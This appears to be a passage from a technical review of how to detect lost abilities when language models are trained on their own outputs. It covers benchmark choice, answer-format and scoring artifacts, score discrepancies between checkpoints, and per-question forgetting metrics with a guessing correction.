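Some of these tests cover the gaps directly, though none covers calibration. PopQA has questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. HumanEval and MBPP both test whether a model can write short Python programs. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and RULER tests whether a model can find and combine details in long inputs, here of up to 32,000 tokens.

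Thede and colleagues further trained seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, of 4 to 80 billion parameters, for legal or medical work. They compared supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference examples, and DPO after supervised fine-tuning. Each trained model answered the suite of about 19,300 questions three times. They reported changes relative to the original model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. Language models graded 14 of the 52 metrics, and the relative changes were similar across ten different judges.

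Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest average drop, 12.7%, compared with 2.4% for DPO. The DPO and supervised runs used different data, so Thede and colleagues repeated DPO under matched conditions and found a drop of 2.7%. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning also recovered some of the loss. Llama's instruction-following scores were 13.5% below the original model's after supervised fine-tuning, and 1.7% below after DPO was added. Among the basic abilities, performance in other languages fell most, with losses of up to 29.4% for Llama under supervised fine-tuning and about 9% under DPO.

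A standard suite can miss a large regression. After training on legal data, Qwen 3 Next 80B gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Someone who ran only the second leaderboard's tests would probably have concluded that the training was harmless. Larger models were not consistently less prone to such losses.

The averages overstate the loss of ability because Thede and colleagues also count unwelcome changes in behaviour. For example, they include a 39.3% drop in Gemma's verbosity score, though shorter answers may not be a loss to a reader who wants a quick answer. But supervised training also lowered Gemma's knowledge-and-skills score by 11.3%, mainly because it got worse at maths and code. The models did not write their own training data. The result suggests that DPO-style loops such as self-play and self-rewarding may do less harm per round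 than supervised training on self-written answers, but it doesn't show how the harm builds up over repeated rounds. Training on Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, caused losses at least as large overall as training on legal and medical text.

### Easy questions for strong models

The strongest models of 2026 need another kind of test. One response to saturation is to write harder questions, as in Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level problems. A model could keep its score on that exam while starting to get worse at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Within each family, the wording, objects or layout change, but the skill stays the same.

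Each model answered every question six times. If it answered question $j$ of a family correctly $c_j$ times, the family's consistency score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A family's consistency score is the chance that all 16 answers are correct when one randomly draws four of the six attempts at each of its four questions. A single wrong answer out of the 24 cuts the score from 1 to 1/3. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency.

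A small loss of reliability is much more visible when the measure is the chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. Suppose that training raises a model's error rate on easy questions from 1% to 2%, with independent errors. Single-try accuracy falls only from 99% to 98%, while the chance of 16 correct answers in a row falls from 85% to 72%. Chance variation also grows on this measure, so the larger drop is not by itself stronger evidence of a regression. Repetition is mainly useful for distinguishing questions that the model always gets right from those it usually gets right. A regression cannot show up on hard questions that the model already failed before training.

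Kelly and colleagues also found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had only one wrong answer out of four. In many cases, the model has the skill but doesn't apply it consistently. Self-training could plausibly make such lapses more common without removing the skill, but nobody has tested this with the exam. Kelly and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after training.

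The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so models should fail less often on ordinary easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which makes the 228 text-only questions the better choice after text-only training. Google has published 112 of the 544 questions and keeps the rest private to limit leaks. Both checkpoints need the same reasoning budget, because Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% on consistency at high effort and 8.0% with almost no reasoning.

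Open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would probably score too low for the exam to be useful, since even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached only 18.6% on consistency. An evaluator can still apply the idea by picking GSM8K problems that M1 solves six times out of six, then having both M1 and M3 attempt each one six more times. M1 has to answer again because it will have passed some problems by luck, so comparing M3 with M1's original perfect record would make M3 look worse even if nothing had changed.

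### A minimum suite

A small suite can cover more ground if each ability has one test that resembles the training data and one that doesn't. "Near" here means similar in language, length and type of request. For a model that trains on short English chat prompts, a reasonable choice would be:

| Ability | Near the training data | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | NQ: factual questions that people typed into a search engine | PopQA, on its most obscure subjects |
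| Academic knowledge | ARC-Challenge | MMLU, especially its professional subjects |
| Maths | GSM8K | MGSM, in languages that M1 handles well |
| Using a given text | BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a short passage | RULER, with 32,000 tokens |
| Writing code | MBPP: short programs from a plain English request | BFCL: choosing functions and filling in their inputs |
| Following instructions | IFEval | MT-Bench, second turn |

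If GSM8K and MGSM scores fall together, the model may have become worse at arithmetic or at planning the steps. If only MGSM falls, the problem is more likely to be with the other languages, which the training didn't cover. A drop on GSM8K alone suggests that the model learned bad habits for that type of question from the self-written data. ARC-Challenge and MMLU aren't interchangeable either, even though both test academic knowledge. In the self-rewarding run, only ARC-Challenge fell.

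Which column a test belongs in depends on the run. For a model that trains on its own solutions to GSM8K-style problems, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments, most of the suite is far from the training data, and even ARC-Challenge belongs in the right-hand column. The evaluator should run M1 on every test before the first round and replace any on which it scores close to chance. For strong models, repeated easy questions can replace tests that have become too easy. The evaluator can compare calibration without extra questions by using the probabilities that M1 and M3 assign to their MMLU answers.

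## Separating lost ability from changed answer format

Alignment training can lower a model's test score without changing what the model knows, because the score also depends on how the software gets an answer from the model's output. Two scoring methods are common. In log-probability scoring, the model writes no reply, and the software takes the answer option with the highest probability as the model's choice. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and the software extracts a final answer from it. A model that has learned to write long conversational replies can lose points under either method.

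### One question scored both ways

Take the question "Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?", with the options A, oxygen; B, carbon dioxide; C, nitrogen; and D, hydrogen. For log-probability scoring in the usual MMLU style, the prompt contains a few solved questions, then this one, then the word "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software looks up the four letters, ignores everything else and picks the highest. Here are some made-up numbers for a seed model M1 and its successor M3:

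| Next token | M1 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Anything else, such as "Plants" | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The software marked M1 correct and M3 wrong, although M3 might well have gone on to write "Plants take in carbon dioxide". It compared four probabilities that add up to only 8%, and their order may have little to do with M3's ability to answer questions about plants.

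An evaluator can check for a changed answer format by adding up the probabilities of the valid answer letters. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter model after chains of fine-tuning runs on short passages of textbook prose. The total fell from 100% to between 85.1% and 90.8%. Accuracy also fell, by 2.4 to 3.8 points in every chain longer than one epoch, but format was probably not the main reason. The letters still held most of the probability, and the losses varied by subject, with one model dropping 10.5 points on computer networks. A change of format alone should affect all subjects about equally, since the questions share one layout.

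Tests such as HellaSwag usually work without letters. The software scores the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(\text{option})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid \text{question},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Every extra token makes the sum of log-probabilities more negative, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.24, "carbon" 0.25, and "dioxide" after "carbon" 0.90. The sums are −1.43 for "oxygen" and −1.49 for "carbon dioxide", so "oxygen" scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.43 and −0.75, so "carbon dioxide" scores higher. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) uses the average per token on a medical test for this reason. But averaging doesn't help with conversational style. If M3 is more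 likely to open with "Plants", both "oxygen" and "carbon" become unlikely first words, and the software is again comparing the small probabilities left for them.

The method suits base models because they haven't been trained to answer conversationally. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) used it on GPT-2 Large, an old base model, and found that accuracy on recently learned facts fell from 92.2% to 40.0% after further training. A preference for chatty openings does not plausibly explain that drop.

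For generated-answer scoring, the prompt includes an instruction to end with a line giving the letter of the answer. M3 generates text until it ends its response or reaches a token limit, and then an extractor searches the text for the letter. M3 might write "carbon dioxide" and never give a letter. It might reach the token limit while still explaining photosynthesis. Or it might answer B and then add that A is the gas plants release and that D is rare in air, so an extractor that takes the last letter mentioned would record D.

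Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) made that last mistake in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. Their first scorer took the last option mentioned as the model's answer. This penalised longer replies and gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points on one set of questions. In self-rewarding, the later models write the longer replies, so the same scorer would produce a false regression.

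### What the self-rewarding caveat covers

Yuan and colleagues' warning about their multiple-choice scores applies to ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SIQA, PIQA and OBQA, which they scored by log-probability, an objective they call "quite different from what our algorithm tries to optimize". Self-rewarding training did not reward the model for assigning a high probability to a bare phrase such as "carbon dioxide" straight after a question.

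The caveat is reasonable and could explain part of the decline on four of those five tests (OBQA rose slightly). It doesn't cover the declines on GSM8K and NQ, which Yuan and colleagues scored by exact match with the reference answer. But exact match can misjudge long replies, so those declines could also partly reflect format. Having M1 and M3 write answers to the same multiple-choice questions would show how much of the drop depends on the scoring.

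Scoring generated answers may not make the loss look smaller. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that most of the loss from supervised fine-tuning appeared on tests where the model writes its answer, such as IFEval, maths and code, while MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA scores stayed fairly stable. The two groups of tests also covered different skills, so the comparison can't separate the effects of scoring method and subject.

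### Settings that move a score

A chat template is the fixed text around a message that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In their self-play runs, Chen and colleagues trained with a simple template that puts an instruction heading before the prompt and a response heading after it. A test that sends bare text or uses another template departs from the format used in that training. Templates can also turn model features on or off. In one run by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the template turned off the model's reasoning by default, so four GPUs spent four hours generating answers in the wrong mode. The run didn't crash and its numbers looked plausible, but when they reran the model, the share of replies without the requested answer line fell from 24% to 1.1%.

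Worked examples in the prompt can raise a score without any training, as they did for Llama 2 on NQ. They usually help most when a model doesn't already use the expected format, so a comparison without examples can favour whichever checkpoint does.

Even with a lenient extractor, a token limit can cut off a reply before it reaches the answer. For the trivia test TriviaQA, *Sparse Memory Finetuning* accepts a reply if a correct answer appears anywhere in it, but limits the reply to 32 tokens, and a polite opening can use up much of that. The same limit can also allow fewer words in one language than in another. In the Greek study, Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. Number formats can also cause scoring errors. The scorer read the Greek "114.200", meaning 114,200, as 114.2 and marked a correct answer wrong, though this affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers.

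Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. If a round of training cuts the probability of a correct one-word answer from 90% to 60%, accuracy on that question stays at 100% at temperature 0 but falls by 30 points at temperature 1. Other decoding settings can lower one checkpoint's score much more than another's. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos added a penalty for repeated text, the original model's score fell by 0.4 points and the fine-tuned model's fell by 9.7.

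### One checkpoint, three MMLU scores

Published scores for zephyr-7b-sft-full, the seed model in the self-play experiments, show how much can change between set-ups. Chen and colleagues reported 60.92 on MMLU in 2024. When Wang and colleagues reran self-play in 2026, they reported 56.90 for the checkpoint of the same name. A third set of scores comes from the official leaderboard run, in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*:

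| Test | Chen and colleagues | Hugging Face | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.31 | 56.90 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 80.82 | 82.79 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 76.09 | 74.19 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 28.73 | 25.85 |

The 4.0-point gap on MMLU is two and a half times the drop Chen and colleagues measured on that test between M1 and M3. Both appendices list five worked examples and plain accuracy for MMLU, and both groups used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the open-source software behind the leaderboard, so the appendices don't explain the gap.

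One possible cause is a change in the checkpoint. In the notes to the self-play code, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) say that the developers of zephyr-7b-sft-full replaced the file after the experiments. According to the title of an issue on uclaml's GitHub page for that code, the new version scores significantly lower on GSM8K. But the two research groups' scores match exactly on Winogrande and almost exactly on HellaSwag, which would be unlikely if they had tested different weights. Hugging Face's scores differ on both tests, so its run is more likely to have used the replacement.

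A difference in how the software handles MMLU therefore seems more likely. The self-play notes specify version 0.4.0 of the harness, and another version may build the prompts or average the subjects differently. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that three implementations of MMLU gave the same models widely different scores and even changed their ranking. In *The lm-evaluation-harness results are different from the leaderboard results*, a forum user had a similar problem with the harness, despite using the leaderboard's numbers of worked examples.

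The notes also say that other versions of the harness give different scores but that "the trend will remain the same". The leaderboard's results for the released self-play models contradict this. In the paper, the GSM8K score rises from 35.10 for M2 to 35.78 for M3. On the leaderboard it falls by almost six points, from 36.69 to 30.86, according to the model pages of UCLA-AGI, the account that released the models (the second figure is from *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter1*).

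The 2026 rerun shows why an evaluator should never copy the reference checkpoint's published score. After three rounds of self-play, M4 scored 57.74 on MMLU. That is a regression of 3.2 points from the 60.92 in the earlier paper, but a gain of 0.8 over the 56.90 that Wang and colleagues measured themselves. Recording the checkpoint's exact version also helps, since a name alone may not identify it.

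### The Greek commonsense deficit

Identical settings are necessary but don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same prompt can suit one checkpoint better than another. The Greek study is the clearest example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use only about 4 billion for each token. The training set had about 118,000 examples, half with written-out reasoning, most of it generated by other companies' models. This fine-tuning poses the same measurement problem as self-alignment, although it is a different method.

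Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared twelve fine-tuned versions, and all of them had a deficit of about 3.0 points on commonsense questions, which looked like forgetting. But all twelve had reasoned at length before answering, so a bias in that method could have affected every result. As a control, Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same 300 questions again with a prompt that allowed only a letter. The deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim of forgetting.

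They conclude that the models kept the capability and that only its expression in long answers changed, but the control doesn't quite establish this. On 300 questions, the swing from −3.0 to +1.7 is about 14 answers. Asking for a letter also removes the reasoning, so a model that had become worse at reasoning through commonsense problems could still pass. The result does rule out the simple explanation that training erased commonsense knowledge, because that should have lowered the score in both formats.

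Their later results suggest that the answer varies by subject. One released model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, often failed to write the answer line that the prompt requested. The first rows for each subject below count all replies, and the second rows count only those with the line:

| Subject | Replies counted | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | All | 92.9 | 83.3 | −9.6 |
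| Maths | With answer line | 96.0 | 95.8 | −0.2 |
| Commonsense | All | 82.4 | 75.8 | −6.6 |
| Commonsense | With answer line | 82.8 | 78.8 | −4.0 |
| Logic | All | 42.6 | 37.3 | −5.3 |
| Logic | With answer line | 42.7 | 39.5 | −3.2 |

Nearly all of the maths deficit disappears, but most of the commonsense deficit remains. The second rows probably overstate the fine-tuned model's performance somewhat, because it may have left out the line more often on questions it was more likely to get wrong. It left the line out of 46% of its logic answers, so the logic comparison covers little more than half of them.

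Missing answer lines can't have caused much of the loss in commonsense accuracy in the model based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Adding a small number of examples in the right format cut the share of commonsense replies without an answer line from 83.5% to 25.7%, but accuracy barely moved, from 53.7 to 53.3. It stayed about ten points below the original model's 63.2. A letter-only test of this model would help, but the result would still need to be read cautiously, because retraining one of the Qwen models with a different random seed moved its average score by as much as 7.7 points.

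### A checking order

When M3 scores below M1, the checks that take the least work come first. The first three mostly reuse existing replies, and every check has to cover both checkpoints.

1. **Read the failed outputs.** Take 50 or so questions that M1 got right and M3 got wrong. If M3's replies contain the right answer, the scorer is at fault. If they state false facts or contain faulty steps, a real loss becomes more likely. Read some questions that changed in the other direction too, since M1 may have suffered from the same scorer. In the Greek study, a stray marker at the start of otherwise correct answers made a grammar judge fail them, and fixing it turned an apparent loss into a gain.

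2. **Count the unparseable and cut-off replies.** Suppose that M1 scores 60% with 1% of its replies unparseable, and M3 scores 55% with 8% unparseable. Among readable replies, M1 is right 60.6% of the time and M3 59.8%, so format could explain most of the gap. If many replies hit the token limit, raise the limit and run those questions again. Under log-probability scoring, the equivalent check is the total probability on the valid letters. Similar counts for both models make format a less likely cause, though a scorer can also misread a reply without reporting an error.

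3. **Re-score with a second extractor.** Use one that accepts only the requested answer line and another that accepts any clear final answer. If the gap shrinks with the second, M3 still answers correctly but has become worse at following the format. If it stays the same, the extractor is probably not the cause. The lenient version mustn't simply search for the right phrase anywhere, because a long reply can mention several options.

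4. **Add worked examples.** Give both models the same five solved questions. If M3 catches up, it still has the ability but needs more help to show it. If both improve equally and the gap remains, lost ability is the better explanation. Examples can also teach a little of the skill itself, so easy ones that mainly show the format are best.

5. **Try both scoring modes on the same questions.** A drop only under log-probability scoring suggests that M3 has moved away from short completions. A drop only in generated answers points to the way it writes or reasons. If the score falls by a similar amount in both, M3 has probably lost some ability.

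The last check works only if M1 does well in both modes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that letter-only answers suited commonsense questions but were useless for logic, where the original model fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that needs to work through a problem can't do so in a single-token answer. If a deficit remains after all five checks, we still can't tell whether the network has lost the knowledge or training has only suppressed it. Distinguishing the two takes a different sort of experiment.

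### When a format failure is still a regression

If M1 answered a plain question correctly and M3 needs five worked examples to do the same, M3 is worse for its users, even if it scores just as well under an ideal prompt. Format changes are a bigger problem for software that parses the model's answers. A program that looks for a final line will fail on about a quarter of the Greek Qwen model's replies, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos count this loss of format compliance as genuine.

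A failure belongs in the report as a regression if it appears in ordinary use, with the model's own chat template, a normal token limit and the kind of request people make. The report should also note that the ability is recoverable and explain how. If the failure appears only when test software sends bare text and compares the probabilities of four answer letters, it is weak evidence of how a chat model performs in use, and the report can mention it as a limit of the test. This judgment can differ between developers, since someone who uses the model to rank options by probability would care a great deal about that failure.

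The most useful report gives scores for both M1 and M3 with the default prompt and with the best prompt found. For maths, the Greek Qwen model's entry would show a 9.6-point drop over all replies and a 0.2-point drop among replies with an answer line. Reporting only the smaller drop would hide the problem from users, while reporting only the larger one would lead developers to look for lost mathematical knowledge that the model probably still has.

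## Looking beneath the average score

Papers on self-alignment usually summarize their benchmark results in one mean score. The mean can rise even when the model gets worse on one of the benchmarks. Within a single benchmark, the score can barely change while the model gets some questions wrong that it used to get right, and others right that it used to get wrong. To find these losses, an evaluator has to compare the results before and after self-alignment for each benchmark, and then for each question.

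### Self-play over four rounds

Chen and colleagues report that four rounds of self-play raised the mean of the six leaderboard tests from 58.14 for M1 to 63.16 for M5. As a control, they also gave M1 one more epoch of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on its original dataset:

| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 25.85 |
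| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 44.39 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 57.76 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 81.69 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 75.77 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 57.89 |
| Mean | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 57.23 |

GSM8K rose by 12.21 points and TruthfulQA by 11.17, which together make up 78% of the summed gain across the six tests. The mean of the other four rose only from 69.6 to 71.3. TruthfulQA is also the test where a more cautious style alone can raise the score.

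MMLU fell by 0.93 points and GSM8K rose by 12, but the changes in correct answers were similar in size because MMLU has more than ten times as many questions. The model answered about 130 fewer questions correctly on MMLU and about 160 more on GSM8K. The average score doesn't reflect this because it gives each test equal weight.

In the control, one more epoch of supervised training lowered MMLU by 3.03 points, over three times as much as four rounds of self-play did. Chen and colleagues also list a model trained from M1 with DPO on about 62,000 answer pairs ranked by GPT-4. It scored 58.52 on MMLU, a drop of 2.40 points. So the small MMLU loss from self-play doesn't suggest that self-written data is especially harmful.

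Neither comparison is exact. The control used all of the roughly 200,000 dialogues in the dataset, while self-play used 50,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds, and in the final round they raised the weight that ties each model to its predecessor from 0.1 to 5. The MMLU score was lowest at M3, just before these changes, and then recovered slightly. The gentler settings may have prevented a further decline.

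They ran a few more tests on the models up to M4. The score on MT-Bench rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10, and accuracy rose on OBQA and on two of three tasks from BBH. On the third, where the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.4%, a difference of four questions out of 250.

### A fifth round

The 2026 rerun by Wang and colleagues went one round further. The first column below gives the mean of its ten tests, and the others leave out tests or keep only the three that mostly measure knowledge:

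| Model | All ten tests | Without IFEval | Without IFEval and GSM8K | MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 44.6 | 38.2 |
| M2 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 38.1 |
| M3 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
| M4 | 41.1 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 38.3 |
| M5 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 37.2 |
| M6 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 35.3 |

The overall mean peaked at M4, after three rounds, and fell by only half a point over the next two, while scores on the knowledge tests fell by 3 points. By M6, MMLU-Pro had fallen from 28.88 for M1 to 25.95, and GPQA from 28.91 to 26.21, in addition to the fall on MMLU described earlier. The ten-test mean was still 2 points higher than M1's, almost entirely because of the gain on IFEval.

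The loss also came late. At M4, MMLU was 0.8 points higher than at the start, so an evaluator who stopped after three rounds would have reported a small gain. Chen and colleagues changed their settings at about the same stage. Wang and colleagues mention no such change in their training, and its absence might explain why their MMLU score kept falling.

Even the gains look different against an earlier checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also tested the base model, Mistral-7B (M0):

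| Test | M0 | M1 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.68 | 25.85 | 35.54 |
| IFEval | 23.63 | 2.76 | 22.88 |
| MMLU | 57.86 | 56.90 | 53.59 |
| Mean of ten tests | 42.51 | 38.56 | 40.62 |

On GSM8K and IFEval, self-play mostly recovered what the model had lost during the earlier supervised fine-tuning. M6 scores below M0 on eight of the ten tests. M1's 2.8% on IFEval is suspiciously low for a model that had just been trained on chat data. A formatting problem may have lowered M1's score, in which case part of the recovery comes from fixing the format rather than from new skill.

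Their supervised comparison gave different results from Chen and colleagues' 2024 control. Further fine-tuning of M1 on the full dataset raised GSM8K to 42.25 and left MMLU at 57.29, slightly above its starting score. In the 2024 control, GSM8K fell a little and MMLU fell by 3 points. Self-play therefore preserved knowledge better than ordinary fine-tuning only in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

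Self-play does not always reduce knowledge by the fifth round. When Wang and colleagues started it directly from Mistral-7B, MMLU rose from 57.86 to 58.05 and MMLU-Pro stayed at about 30, although GPQA fell by 1.1 points and MuSR by 2.7. The mean barely changed, ending at 42.3.

### Why later rounds become unstable

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the self-play loss. The first appears when the model gets good at imitating the dataset. If its answer $y'$ is identical to the dataset's answer $y$, the two terms in the loss cancel, and the loss equals $\log 2$ whatever the model's parameters are. The loss then no longer guides training, but it doesn't push the model towards worse answers either, so this can't be the whole explanation. Presumably the small differences in wording that remain between the two answers steer the training instead, and they have little to do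 with quality.

The second feature is the reference model. The loss rewards a rise in an answer's probability relative to the previous model, but the model generates answers according to the probability itself. Suppose training doubles the probability of the dataset's answer from 0.001 to 0.002 and leaves the model's own answer at 0.010. The loss has improved, but the model is still five times as likely to write its own answer. Wang and colleagues found this mismatch in nearly half of the training examples for M3, where the dataset's answer had the larger relative gain but the lower probability.

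Their alternative, T-SPIN, brings in a third answer $y_0$, which M1 wrote before self-play began, and drops the reference model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to prefer the dataset's answer to the previous model's. The second trains it to prefer the previous model's answer to M1's, so it can still learn when the dataset's and previous model's answers have become similar. $\alpha$ scales the differences and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and left out the second term in the first round.

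With T-SPIN, the mean score across the ten tests rose in every round and reached 43.5 at M6. The mean without IFEval and GSM8K also rose, from 44.6 at M1 to 45.4 at M6, and scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA all ended slightly higher than they began. When training started from Mistral-7B, T-SPIN raised the mean from 42.5 to 45.0, but the MuSR score fell by 2.8 points.

One control run, which dropped the reference model but did not add the third answer, helps separate the two explanations. Its mean ended at 41.8, well below full T-SPIN, but its MMLU score was 56.96, level with M1's. In this experiment, removing the reference model was enough to prevent the MMLU loss, and the third answer mainly helped with GSM8K and IFEval. This is surprising because a reference model is supposed to keep training from drifting. The evidence is only tentative, since each variant was run once.

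An earlier attempt at a cure went the other way and tied the model more tightly to its origin. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, added a penalty for distance from the base model, in their case Google's gemma-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters. This amounts to replacing the reference model with a blend,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\;\propto\;\pi_{M_t}^{\,\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha},$$

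where $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary self-play and a smaller $\alpha$ pulls the model back towards the base. They call the method α-SPIN. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, the models stayed so close to gemma-2b that their scores hardly improved, so the published results use 0.95.

Alami and colleagues also varied where the losing answers came from. The official self-play code draws them evenly from the last two models. With that mixture, the mean of the six leaderboard tests rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third, while MMLU fell from 41.01 to 40.54. With losing answers from the latest model only, the mean went from 46.63 to 46.69 and MMLU from 41.03 to 40.93. The version that improved more also lost slightly more on MMLU, but a difference of less than half a point is too small to support a conclusion. They give no scores for gemma-2b itself, so we can't tell whether the first round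 caused any loss.

### From tests to questions

A test score is an average too, and it has the same weakness. Harmon and colleagues argue that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable: a model that forgets one US president hasn't made up for it by learning another. They therefore compare the two checkpoints question by question. Suppose that M1 and M3 answer the same 1,000 questions, with these made-up results:

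| | M3 right | M3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **M1 right** | 620 kept | 80 forgotten |
| **M1 wrong** | 70 newly right | 230 still wrong |

Forgetting $F$ is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong. Backward transfer $BT$ is the share that go from wrong to right. If $a_0$ is accuracy before training and $a_1$ is accuracy after it, then

$$F=\frac{n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N},\qquad BT=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{N},\qquad a_1-a_0=BT-F,$$

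where each $n$ counts questions and $N$ is the total. In the example, forgetting is 8%, backward transfer is 7%, and accuracy drops by a single point, from 70% to 69%.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on 512 questions from each of four unrelated tests. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. These changes almost cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 0.05 percentage points.

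Comparing the average accuracies of two models gives very little information about forgetting. In the self-rewarding run, MMLU accuracy went from 69.34% for M1 to 69.37% for M3. M3 may have forgotten nothing, or it may have forgotten the answers to as many as 30.6% of the questions, because M1 could have correctly answered every question that M3 got wrong. The true figure is surely nearer zero, but finding it requires the individual answers. Saving them during a test run takes almost no extra effort, whereas recovering them later means running both models again.

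### Taking out the lucky guesses

Some flips result from guessing. If M1 guesses correctly on a four-option question and M3 guesses incorrectly, the question counts as forgotten even though neither model could answer it reliably. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% forgetting and 25% backward transfer.

Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these flips. Like the guessing formula given earlier, their estimate treats a model as either knowing an answer or picking at random among $k$ options. Random picks produce $k-1$ wrong answers for each right one, so the share of questions that M1 got right by luck is $(1-a_0)/(k-1)$. They multiply this by the share that M3 gets wrong, $1-a_1$:

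$$C=\frac{(1-a_0)(1-a_1)}{k-1},\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-C,\,0),\qquad BT_{\text{true}}=\max(BT-C,\,0)$$

The same reasoning in the other direction gives the same $C$, so one number corrects both quantities. On these assumptions, a model can forget at most the share it knew to begin with.

Their example contains an error. For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, they state that the corrected figure is "only about 6%". By their formula, $C$ is $0.2\times0.3/3$, or 2 points, so the corrected figure should be 8%.

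A bigger problem is the multiplication. It treats a question that M1 had to guess as no more likely than any other to be wrong for M3. In reality, hard questions tend to stay hard. Take two models that both score 70% on four-option questions and don't know exactly the same ones. To reach 70% with the help of guessing, each must be ignorant of 40% of the questions. On those, the chance of a right guess followed by a wrong one is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34$, so

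$$0.40\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac34=0.075.$$

Guessing alone produces 7.5% forgetting and 7.5% backward transfer, although the two models have identical knowledge. The formula for $C$ subtracts only 3%, which leaves 4.5% as "true" forgetting. In general, chance flips in this situation equal $(1-a)/k$, where $a$ is the accuracy of both models. The gap matters even more for strong models. At 90% accuracy, chance flips are 2.5%, but the formula subtracts only 0.3%.

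This changes the interpretation of the made-up example. Raw forgetting was 8% and $C$ is 3.1%, so the correction leaves 4.9%, which appears to be a real loss on 49 questions. But if M1 and M3 have to guess on nearly the same questions, guessing explains almost all of it.

### Running one checkpoint twice

Real models favor certain options and repeat certain mistakes, which produces fewer flips than random guessing would. The combined effect of these tendencies can't be worked out from the accuracies, so it is better to measure the chance flips directly. The evaluator runs M1 on the whole test twice, with the same prompts but a different random seed, and counts the flips between the two runs. Because the model is the same, any flip must come from randomness in its answers.

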